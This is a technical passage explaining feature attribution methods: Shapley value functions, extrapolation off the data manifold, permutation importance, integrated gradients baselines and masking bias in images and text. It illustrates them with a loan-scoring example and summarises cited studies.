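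Suppose the response to a drug depends on gene $x_2$, but a lasso model keeps only the correlated gene $x_1$. Interventional Shapley values give $x_2$ no credit, while conditional values give both genes similar credit, so a biologist would test both. However, conditional values do not show which gene matters, and they would also give credit to an irrelevant gene correlated with a relevant one. Chen and colleagues found another solution, which was to keep the interventional values but train an elastic net, a regression method that spreads its weights over correlated features.

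This view fits the loan example better than the claim that one value function is always right. The attributions (2, 0) describe which fields the bank's software uses, and (1.05, 0.95) describe how informative each field is about the score. Crediting a feature that the model ignores can also be useful, for instance to show that the model's scores are related to a protected characteristic.

Kumar and colleagues object to both approaches. They argue that interventional values depend on the model's output at implausible inputs. They also argue that conditional values depend on which features the analyst chooses to list, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the bank's form records spending in two identical columns. At (2, 2), income's conditional attribution falls from 1.05 to 0.73, and each spending column gets 0.63. The model ignores both spending columns, yet together they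 get more than income, the only feature it uses. The interventional attributions remain 2 for income and 0 for each spending column.

Chen and colleagues (2020) give a milder example with real data. They trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit under conditional Shapley values, and the other features' importance fell. Analysts who report conditional values should therefore also report which features they included in the explanation and why.

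Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whichever value function the analyst uses. Take a model with one standard normal input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$. Its average output is 0 and its output at $x=1$ is 2, so the input gets an attribution of +2. This output is the model's maximum, so a person at $x=1$ would lower her score by increasing $x$, even though the positive attribution might suggest the opposite. So even with interventional values, which worked well for resetting features in the LendingClub test, an applicant cannot generally work out what to change.

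### Adding causal assumptions

Neither value function describes what would happen if the applicant's real income changed and her spending changed with it, which requires assumptions about which features influence which. *Causal Shapley values* use the value function $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, as Janzing and colleagues do, but intervene on the features in the real world, so a change in one feature carries over to the features it influences. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, keep the conditional value function but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

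For the applicant at (2, 2), three causal assumptions give these attributions for income and spending:

| Assumption | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Income influences spending | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Spending influences income | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.1, 1.9) |
| A third factor influences both | (2, 0) | (1.05, 0.95) |

If spending influenced income, setting spending to 2 would raise expected income to 1.9, which gives the same result as conditional values. If a third factor influenced both, setting spending would not change income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, in linear models with two features, the causal values equal the interventional ones when the features share a common cause and equal the conditional ones when each feature influences the other.

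All three assumptions are compatible with a correlation of 0.95, so the data cannot determine which row of the table applies. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues consider interventional and conditional values more practical because analysts rarely know the causal structure.

Sun and colleagues want to use more of that structure when analysts know it. They object that conditional values reverse cause and effect. In the loan example, if income influences spending, the 1.9 comes from inferring income from spending, so spending gets credit for something it did not produce. They also object that asymmetric values give a cause no credit for its interactions with its effects. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of to whole features, which separates a feature's direct influence on the prediction from its influence through other features. They prove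 that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential, but it requires a complete causal diagram.

### Computing cost and recent positions

Interventional values are more common in practice partly because they take less computation. For a linear model, each one takes a single multiplication, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Conditional values require an expectation for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. For normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues reduced the computation in 2020 by doing the exponential part once and reusing it for every applicant.

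In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that conditional Shapley values are harder to compute than baseline and interventional ones for some models, unless P equals NP. For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, with a finite dataset as the input distribution, baseline and interventional values take polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Conditional values are NP-hard for these models, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them exactly in every case unless P equals NP. If the features are independent, conditional and interventional values are the same and therefore equally hard to compute.

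Interventional values can also be hard to compute exactly. Marzouk and colleagues show this for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote and for several kinds of neural network, in some cases even with a single baseline. These results concern the worst case, and analysts can still use approximations.

Enouen and Liu train an additive model, a sum of simple functions of one or a few features, with random subsets of the inputs hidden. The trained model returns approximate conditional Shapley values in a single pass, which avoids repeating the calculation for each case. They chose conditional values because they think interventional ones overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of its data. For conditional values, they also propose checking whether an additive model of single features can match the original model's accuracy. If it cannot, interactions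 probably matter, and an analyst should be wary of any explanation that gives each feature one number.

Recent papers disagree on which value function to use. Enouen and Liu use conditional values throughout, Sun and colleagues reject both standard versions in favour of causal ones, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the choice "a source of controversy" and computes both. Reporting both is sensible when the purpose is unclear, because a large difference between them shows that correlations are affecting the explanation.

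## When inputs unlike the data mislead

The income-only loan model gave sensible scores even to implausible applicants. A more flexible model may not, because training hardly constrains its predictions far from the data. Two models can therefore agree on every real input but differ elsewhere, and an explanation method that tests them on off-manifold inputs can give them very different attributions.

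### An accident of extrapolation

Take the same applicants as before, with income $x_1$ and spending $x_2$ both standard normal and a correlation of 0.95. Suppose the bank retrains its model with a more flexible algorithm and gets

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_1-x_2>1.5].$$

The extra 10 points were unintended. Training produced a formula that jumps when income far exceeds spending, and no training case corrected it. The difference $x_1-x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it exceeds 1.5 for only about one applicant in a million. A test set of 10,000 applicants would almost certainly contain none, so the new model would look identical to the old one.

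For the applicant at (2, 2), the score is still 2, but most of the attributions change:

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Interventional | 0.00 | 8.91 | 0.00 | 2 | 5.46 | −3.46 |
| Conditional | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The problem is in $v(\{1\})$. The baseline pairs an income of 2 with spending of 0, which triggers the extra term and gives a score of 12. The interventional value function pairs that income with the spending of random applicants. About 69% of them spend less than 0.5, so the expected score is $2+6.9=8.9$. Adding the applicant's own spending lowers the score to 2, and both methods attribute the drop to spending. Under the old model, both methods gave (2, 0).

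If the trained model subtracted 10 points instead of adding them, almost no real applicant's score would change, but the interventional attributions would be −1.46 for income and 3.46 for spending. So the training data do not determine even the signs of the attributions.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, ran a very similar experiment. They used two features that had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and the outcome equalled the first. They altered the model only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. The altered model had a test error of zero, yet interventional Shapley values ranked the irrelevant feature first for more than half of 500 test points, compared with none before the alteration.

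Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the general reason in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If the data always satisfy some equation, anyone can use it to rewrite the model without changing its output on the data. For example, if spending always equalled income, each applicant would get the same score from the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1-2x_2$. At (2, 2), the formulas' interventional attributions would be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (6, −4), but their conditional attributions would all be (1, 1).

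Frye and colleagues also demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changes in its output caused by switching the recorded sex. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. The researchers changed this network deliberately, but ordinary training can also produce any of several models that fit the data equally well.

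### Permutation importance with correlated features

Shuffling one column also creates inputs unlike the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later revised with Zhou) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant, so the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

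To measure the effect, they simulated data from a known formula with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

The features were independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. Each of the 50 repetitions involved drawing 2,000 cases, training a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and ranking the features by permutation importance.

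With no correlation, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear models still gave the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that a linear model's permutation importance depends only on each feature's coefficient and variance, so shuffling does not by itself favour correlated features. The distortion appears when a flexible model extrapolates. In a variant of the simulation, more data removed the distortion at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones.

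A simpler case shows what goes wrong in a random forest. Suppose $y$ depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is closely correlated with $x_1$. Each tree sorts inputs into leaves by its splits and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. An input with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$ has no training cases nearby, so some trees group it with cases that are high on both features and others with cases that are low on both. Shuffling $x_2$ creates such inputs, so it changes the forest's predictions even though $x_2$ does not affect the outcome. Neural networks behaved differently, in that predictions from networks trained on fresh draws of the same kind of data varied more from one network to another as inputs moved farther from the data, and this variation made the shuffled feature look important.

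Hooker and Mentch recommend either keeping the shuffled values realistic or refitting the model:

- Conditional permutation draws new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features. This requires a model of that distribution.
- Dropping the feature and refitting measures how much accuracy the new model loses. This requires a new model for every feature.
- Permuting the feature and refitting does the same but keeps the number of features constant, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

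In the simulation, these remedies ranked the features in the same order, but they gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ less importance as the correlation rose, because they measure only what a feature adds beyond the others. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or permuting correlated pairs together and then refitting the model.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the simulation with a different definition of the correct importance. They prove that permutation importance keeps its link to the total Sobol' index when features are correlated, if the replacement values are conditional draws. At a correlation of 0.9, their definition gives an importance of about 0.03 for $x_1$, compared with 0.18 for $x_3$ and 0.04 for $x_7$, which has only half the coefficient of $x_1$. With ordinary shuffling, their linear model and neural network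 left $x_1$ close to its value without correlation, 0.17, and only the random forest went above it. The forest's excess is an extrapolation error, but the gap between 0.17 and 0.03 arises because ordinary and conditional shuffling measure different things.

Their version of conditional permutation first converts each feature's values to normal scores by rank. It then predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. Shuffling the errors without first converting to normal scores can still produce values outside a feature's range. The method reproduces the data distribution exactly if the features are jointly normal after that conversion.

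They also tested it on the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas with an average house value of 22.5. The most accurate of their three models on test data was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its mean squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average value every time would give a total error of about 84. With their conditional shuffling, the increase fell to 0.72, and the feature dropped from first place in the importance ranking to near the bottom. The result also depends on which alternative to ordinary shuffling is used, since knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features designed to preserve their correlations, reduced the increase only to 54.

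SHAP had similar problems with this regression. For one case with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax rate received an attribution of 448, and the predictions used to compute it included one of about −1,000. The random forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of observed house values and so stay within the observed range. In the earlier simulation, however, the forest gave misleading results and the linear model was reliable. The harm from off-manifold inputs depends on how the model extrapolates, which test accuracy does not measure.

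### Shapley values on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues argue that interventional Shapley values can be wrong even about why a model flagged a case. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector identified these points perfectly. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest attributions, since they differ from the rest.

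The interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because about half of the background rows have the opposite hidden value. Combining one of these rows with part of the outlier creates new disagreements between features, so the method produces new outliers.

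They found another symptom in global explanations, which average each feature's attribution to the predicted probability of the correct class. This average is supposed to show how much the feature contributes to accuracy. In a model that estimates the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight closely correlated measurements, one feature had a large negative interventional average, as if the model would do better without it. No feature had a large negative conditional average.

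*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 thesis, gives less cause for concern. On four prediction tasks from US census data, it used both kinds of Shapley value to test whether a model treats groups differently, and the results were nearly identical. But the models were linear, so they could not behave erratically away from the data. The thesis also compared only whole distributions of attributions, and it notes that individual explanations may still differ.

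### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional values avoid off-manifold inputs only if the analyst knows the conditional distribution, but analysts almost always have to estimate it. The obvious way is to average the model's output over the rows that match the applicant on the kept features. This works for a few yes-or-no features but fails for continuous ones. If nobody else has exactly the same income, the only matching row is the applicant's own, so $v(\{1\})$ equals her actual score. The same happens if nobody else has exactly the same spending. Every feature then gets the same attribution, whatever the model does, as *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains.

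Frye and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first trains a generative model, a neural network that learns to fill in the hidden features from the kept ones. An analyst can reuse it to explain any model of the same data. The second trains a surrogate, a network that predicts the original model's output when some features are hidden. The surrogate must be retrained for each model, but it was more accurate on all four of their datasets and used about a tenth as many model evaluations. On the abalone data, the mean squared error in estimating the prediction from partial inputs was 0.065 with interventional draws, 0.029 with the generative model and 0.020 with the surrogate.

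Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate that minimises its error on the training rows reproduces the matching-row average and so fails in the same way when values are unique. Strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising individual rows, can prevent this. Frye and colleagues also chose their settings by the error on held-out data, which helps detect memorisation. Sampling from a known conditional distribution avoids the problem, but Yeh and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 100 times as many model runs as most other value functions.

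*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends parametric methods, such as fitting a normal distribution, when the analyst can specify the data distribution almost correctly. In the loan example, she would have to estimate one correlation. If she estimated it as 0.8 instead of 0.95, the conditional draws would include some applicants with an income of 2 and spending below 0.5. The expected score given income would rise from 2.00 to 2.33, and the attributions would become 1.36 and 0.64 instead of 1.05 and 0.95. Part of this error comes from underestimating how well spending predicts income, and part from the extra term, which the conditional method was supposed to avoid. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) makes the general point that conditional methods inherit the density estimator's errors.

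### Other costs of staying on the manifold

Even perfect conditional values give credit to features the model ignores, as the previous section showed. In the experiment by Taufiq and colleagues, these values ranked the irrelevant feature first for more than 30% of points before the model was altered.

Conditional attributions also do not show behaviour that the current data rarely trigger. For the loan model, they are 1.05 and 0.95 with or without the extra term. Suppose the bank starts recording only spending on its own card, and the correlation between income and recorded spending falls to 0.5. About one applicant in 15 would then get the extra 10 points. An auditor who had seen only conditional values from the old data would have had no warning of this, but interventional values of 5.46 and −3.46 would have given her a reason to investigate.

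Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which discards interventional draws that fall outside a chosen region around the data and averages the rest. If the region is all points where income and spending differ by at most 1.5, the method never triggers the extra term. But for an applicant who spends 2, it keeps only incomes between 0.5 and 3.5, whose average is 1.14 instead of 0. The attributions become 1.43 for income and 0.57 for spending. Narrowing the permitted difference to 1 gives 1.24 and 0.76, closer to the conditional values. They acknowledge this trade-off between protection from extrapolation and accuracy about what the model uses. In their experiment, ManifoldShap ranked the irrelevant feature first for about 10% of points with the altered model and 4% with the original.

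### Small steps off the manifold

*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) argues that an explanation method sometimes needs inputs off the data manifold. Suppose the data lie along a line in a two-dimensional space, and a classifier's boundary crosses that line. Moving inputs along the line can show where the boundary crosses it but not at what angle, so many boundaries fit the results equally well. Similarly, if spending always equalled income, no realistic input could show which of the two the model used.

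The method of Vu and colleagues moves inputs a very small distance at right angles to the data manifold. It first learns a representation of the data in two or three dimensions and fits a flat surface to the data around the case being explained and around several other cases from each class. It then adds random noise to each case and subtracts the part of the noise that lies along the local surface. Vu and colleagues prove that, if the data lie on a flat surface and the steps are small enough, steps at right angles distort the distances between data points less in the worst case than steps along the surface do.

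Vu and colleagues combined these perturbations with LIME and found that its explanations generally improved on text and image data. On product reviews, for example, LIME recovered more of the words that a logistic regression used. This is a fairly easy test, because the log odds of a logistic regression are linear everywhere, so the model does not behave strangely away from the data manifold. The method also changes how LIME measures the distance between inputs, so the improvement may not come entirely from the direction of the perturbations. Vu and colleagues say that a good low-dimensional representation could be very difficult to find for more complex data.

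Small steps would work well for the applicant at (2, 2). They would show that the score follows income and not spending, but they would never reach the region with the extra 10 points, so they would not reveal that it exists. Hooker and Mentch point out that local explanations in general can miss a threshold that is not close to any observed data.

### When unrealistic inputs are informative

A combination of feature values can be rare in the data and still be possible. A high earner could cut her spending before applying for a loan, and a hospital could start giving a strong treatment to mild cases that used to get a weak one. If someone could produce the combination by intervening, it is reasonable to ask how the model would respond. The answer describes only the model, which may predict very badly for mildly ill patients on the strong treatment if its training data included none. This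 reasoning doesn't extend to a 22-year-old with 38 years in the same job, because no intervention could produce one.

Off-manifold inputs are also useful for studying the model's mechanism. An engineer checking whether the software reads the spending field needs to change spending while holding income fixed. But a Shapley value summarizes the result poorly, since −3.46 averages over inputs where the extra term applies and others where it does not. Frye and colleagues object that such averages are not a controlled study of the model. Plotting the score against spending with income held at 2 is more informative. The score is 2 when spending is at least 0.5 and jumps to 12 below that. Hooker and Mentch draw the part of each curve near the data as a solid line. Here the solid part would run from about 1.3 to 2.5, so a reader could see that the jump lies outside it.

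Robustness tests need inputs that are absent from the training data. If a clerk leaves the spending field blank and the software fills in the average, the applicant becomes (2, 0) and her score rises to 12. The zero baseline is then a realistic test input, and an audit restricted to the original data would miss the fault.

### Detecting off-manifold inputs

An analyst can estimate the density of the data and flag perturbed inputs where it is very low. At (2, 0), each value is ordinary by itself, but the joint density is about 100 million times lower than at (2, 2). Taufiq and colleagues describe setting the cutoff either at a fixed density or at the boundary of the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. Density is hard to estimate with many features, a difficulty that also affects conditional values. A density cutoff also depends on the scale of the features,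 so taking the logarithm of income can change which inputs the analyst flags.

Nearest-neighbour methods check whether perturbed inputs resemble the data without estimating a density. The analyst measures the distance from each perturbed input to the closest real one and compares it with the usual distances between real inputs. She still has to decide how much a thousand dollars of income counts relative to a year of age, and with many features most points are about equally far apart. Vu and colleagues add that straight-line distance ignores the shape of the data. If the data form a spiral, two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve.

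She can also train a classifier to tell perturbed inputs from real ones. If it succeeds on new examples, the perturbations are recognisably different from the data. Vu and colleagues found that classifiers easily recognised LIME and SHAP perturbations of image data, but recognised the team's own perturbations much less often. Their steps on images were only about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, however, so we can conclude little from this result about methods that replace whole features. A classifier may also fail because it is weak, or succeed because of a harmless difference, such as perturbed incomes that include cents when real applicants enter whole dollars.

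All these checks test whether an input is unusual, not whether the model predicts badly there. Under the old income-only model, (2, 0) was just as unusual but caused no problem. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of predictions on perturbed inputs with that on real ones. For the Boston regression, the perturbed predictions had a long tail of absurd values, which conditional shuffling greatly reduced. In the loan example, scores around 12 would stand out because almost no real applicant scores above 4. This check can miss errors from a random forest, whose wrong predictions can still fall within the ordinary range.

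Hooker and Mentch's finding that neural networks disagreed with each other suggests a more direct check, which is to train several equally accurate models and compare their predictions on the perturbed inputs. Where the models disagree, the data do not determine the prediction, and attributions that depend on those inputs may change the next time the bank retrains its model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models of the same type can make the same mistake. Hooker and Mentch found that random forests were consistently biased on inputs far from the data, so an analyst should include more than one type of model.

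## Masking images and deleting words

A patch of an image or a word in a sentence has no obvious substitute, whereas in a table an analyst can replace one applicant's income with another's. A black square over a dog's face is itself a visible object, and deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Researchers have tried many replacement rules for images and text, but nearly all add some information as well as removing it.

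### Filling in a patch

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | All detail in the patch | A hard-edged block |
| Mean colour of the dataset | All detail in the patch | A hard-edged block, usually less stark |
| Blur | Fine detail | Leaves rough shapes and colours |
| Random noise | All detail in the patch | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
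| The same patch from another photograph | This image's content | Real content that may clash with the rest |
| Generative inpainting | Whatever the surroundings do not imply | Realistic content, possibly the same kind of object |

Generative inpainting fills the gap with plausible content from an image-generating model. It is the closest of these fills to a conditional draw, so the classifier does not have to extrapolate far. But if a dog's head is removed and its body remains, the inpainter will probably paint another dog's head. The class score will then hardly fall, and the head will get little credit even if the classifier relies on it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, add that such methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts.

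### Baselines for integrated gradients

The effect of a fill is easiest to see in integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. The method needs the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. It fades the picture in from a baseline $x'$ to the actual image $x$ and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

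The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ for any baseline, but the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero for every pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution however much the network relies on them, so the black parts of a killer whale never show up as important. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that any single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour. Likewise, if the baseline for medical records is all zeros, a blood sugar of zero gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

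Take a tiny edge detector with the score $f=x_1(1-x_2)$, which is highest when the left pixel is white (1) and the right pixel is black (0). For the input (1, 0) the score is 1, and integrated gradients gives:

| Baseline | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Farthest image (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

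The detector depends on both pixels equally, but a black baseline credits only the white pixel and a white baseline only the black one.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier. The farthest-image baseline sets each pixel to whichever extreme is farther from its actual value. It differs from the original at every pixel, so any pixel can get credit, but it is a high-contrast negative of the original and hardly represents missing information. A blurred baseline gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours and therefore favours fine detail. A random-noise baseline doesn't favour any colour, but in any one draw some pixels match the original by chance and get no credit.

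Averaging over many baselines removes those accidental blind spots. The result is a method called expected gradients, which draws the baseline from a distribution $D$ and the position along the path from a uniform distribution:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Using the training images as $D$ is similar to using background data for interventional Shapley values. Getting stable attributions takes more samples than with a single baseline, and the half-faded images along the path are still unlike anything in the training data.

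The choice of $D$ may also affect how smooth the map looks. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so a network can rely on one and ignore the others. Independent noise makes neighbouring pixels differ. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this as a reason some noise-based methods produce smooth maps. If they are right, part of the smoothness comes from the noise, not the network.

They also removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images to see which baseline's ranking lowered the class score fastest. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did just as well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline.

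### Sobol' indices for image regions

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, applied Sobol' indices to image classifiers. Their method explains one image at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid. A mask is a list of 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each region. Draw two tables of 32 masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range more evenly than ordinary random draws.
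2. Build the hybrid tables of the pick-and-freeze procedure by swapping one region's column at a time.
3. Apply each mask to the image. A region with pixel values $x_i$ and mask value $M_i$ becomes $M_ix_i+(1-M_i)\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed fill such as black. A mask value of 1 leaves the region unchanged, 0 replaces it completely, and values in between fade it.
4. Run the classifier on all the masked images and estimate each region's total index with the squared-difference formula.

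This takes $32\times(121+2)=3{,}936$ runs per image. (Fel and colleagues call the third step "inpainting", but it doesn't generate any content.)

RISE, the main competing method that also needs only a model's outputs, switches random groups of regions on and off over 8,000 runs. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues measured how quickly a class score fell as they greyed out the highest-ranked pixels. Lower is better on this measure, and on a ResNet50V2 network their method scored 0.121, integrated gradients 0.123 and RISE 0.127. First-order indices did worse, at 0.170, which suggests that interactions between regions matter. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, scored 0.350, worse than removing pixels in random order (0.235).

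In another test, the highest-scoring pixel had to fall inside a box that people had drawn around the object. With a ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, the Sobol' method succeeded 89.6% of the time and took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE succeeded 86.4% of the time and took 13.2 seconds. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, reached 90.4% in 0.015 seconds. This test favours explanations that match human expectations, so a correct map would fail if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

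The masks for different regions are independent by design, so the variance divides exactly and the difficulty with correlated inputs does not arise. But the index has a different meaning than it had for a climate model, where the variance came from real uncertainty about quantities such as emissions. Here the variance comes from the masks, which do not represent uncertainty about the photograph. The index describes how a classifier's score for one photograph responds to a kind of fading that the analyst designed. An index over natural images would be needed to describe how the score varies between photographs.

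The fill therefore affects the index directly. Suppose the score is the sum of the brightness of two regions, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. Each region's variance is proportional to $(x_i-\mu)^2$. With a black fill, the bright region gets 95% of the variance and the dark one 5%. With a mid-grey fill the shares are 64% and 36%, and with a white fill they are 2% and 98%. If a region is entirely the fill's colour, masking it changes nothing, so its index is zero for any classifier. Integrated gradients likewise assigns zero to a region that matches its baseline.

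The distribution of the masks also matters, as Fel and colleagues found with film reviews. They deleted a word whenever its mask value was below 0.5, so a typical mask removed half the review. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify reviews, the better variant of their Sobol' method scored 0.598 in a word-deletion test (lower is better), compared with 0.531 for deleting one word at a time. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, so that masks removed about one word in 20, the Sobol' score improved to 0.527.

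Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains "dull" or "boring", and one review contains both. If the masks delete half the words, each of these words has a first-order index of 1/3, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. If the masks delete 5% of the words, the interaction accounts for 90%, because the label changes only when a mask deletes both words, which is rare.

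Attribution maps remained less useful than researchers had hoped, even as their benchmark scores improved. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reported that the maps helped users find biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. One explanation the thesis explores is that a map shows where a network detects evidence but not what it detects there.

### Missingness bias

A fill can also disrupt a classifier's use of the parts still visible. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs, and the network increasingly predicted mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the network's predictions had little to do with the original subject. The predictions changed quickly even when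 they covered the least relevant patches first.

A convolutional network slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot skip a patch. A vision transformer converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position, and it can run on any subset of the tokens. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a transformer similar in size to their convolutional network, a ResNet, it usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. Dropping tokens was only part of the reason, because the transformer was also much less biased than the ResNet when they blacked out patches instead, though dropping tokens reduced the bias further. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so they still give the outline of the gap.

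Other fills did not solve the problem for the ResNet. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the information in place.

These biases carried over into explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations were correct. Removing the top-ranked patches provided stronger evidence. The transformer's predictions changed faster when patches were removed according to its own explanations than according to random ones.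 For the ResNet, the effects of following its own explanations and random ones were indistinguishable.

Training the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out largely removed the bias, though the explanations then describe the retrained network.

Later work has mostly confirmed the contrast between the two architectures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are removed. Transformers can still misclassify images when patches are blacked out instead. Sridhar and colleagues describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

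MCal is a proposed correction for the bias that masking causes. It leaves the model unchanged and transforms its output scores $z$ into $Wz+b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen so that a masked input gets the class that the model gave the complete input. This takes little compute, since a model with two classes requires fitting only six numbers. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did.

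However, the correction may penalise reasonable answers. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" may be a reasonable label for what remains, but the fitting procedure counts it as an error. An explanation of the corrected model also reflects the correction. A result from Sridhar and colleagues complicates the case for dropping patches, because it suggests that a model that accepts missing values does not necessarily treat them as neutral. XGBoost, a method that builds models from decision trees, accepts tables with missing values, but using this feature made the bias worse on two datasets.

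### Removing words from text

Jain and colleagues remark that words, unlike objects in images, are easy to remove. But the shorter text can have a different meaning, and the words after the gap shift position. Analysts can avoid the shift by replacing the word with a mask token or padding (a token that normally fills unused space). They can also leave the word in place and change the attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use when processing the others. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask to avoid the shift, and because deletion would require splitting the text into tokens again.

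Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal studied the problem of unfamiliar inputs for text in 2021. Sridhar and colleagues cite their work for the finding that explanations often reflect artefacts of removing parts of the input instead of the model's reasoning. They also list it among approaches that train a model on inputs with missing parts so that such inputs become familiar.

A language model can also generate the replacement words. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tested this on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both small by current standards. In one example, BERT correctly classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To compute one of the changes that are averaged into the Shapley value of "plot", the language model replaced "confusing" with "brief" and "plot" with "practice". BERT gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative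 and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. In this draw, "plot" therefore appears to lower the probability by 0.48, but that difference depends as much on "practice" as on "plot".

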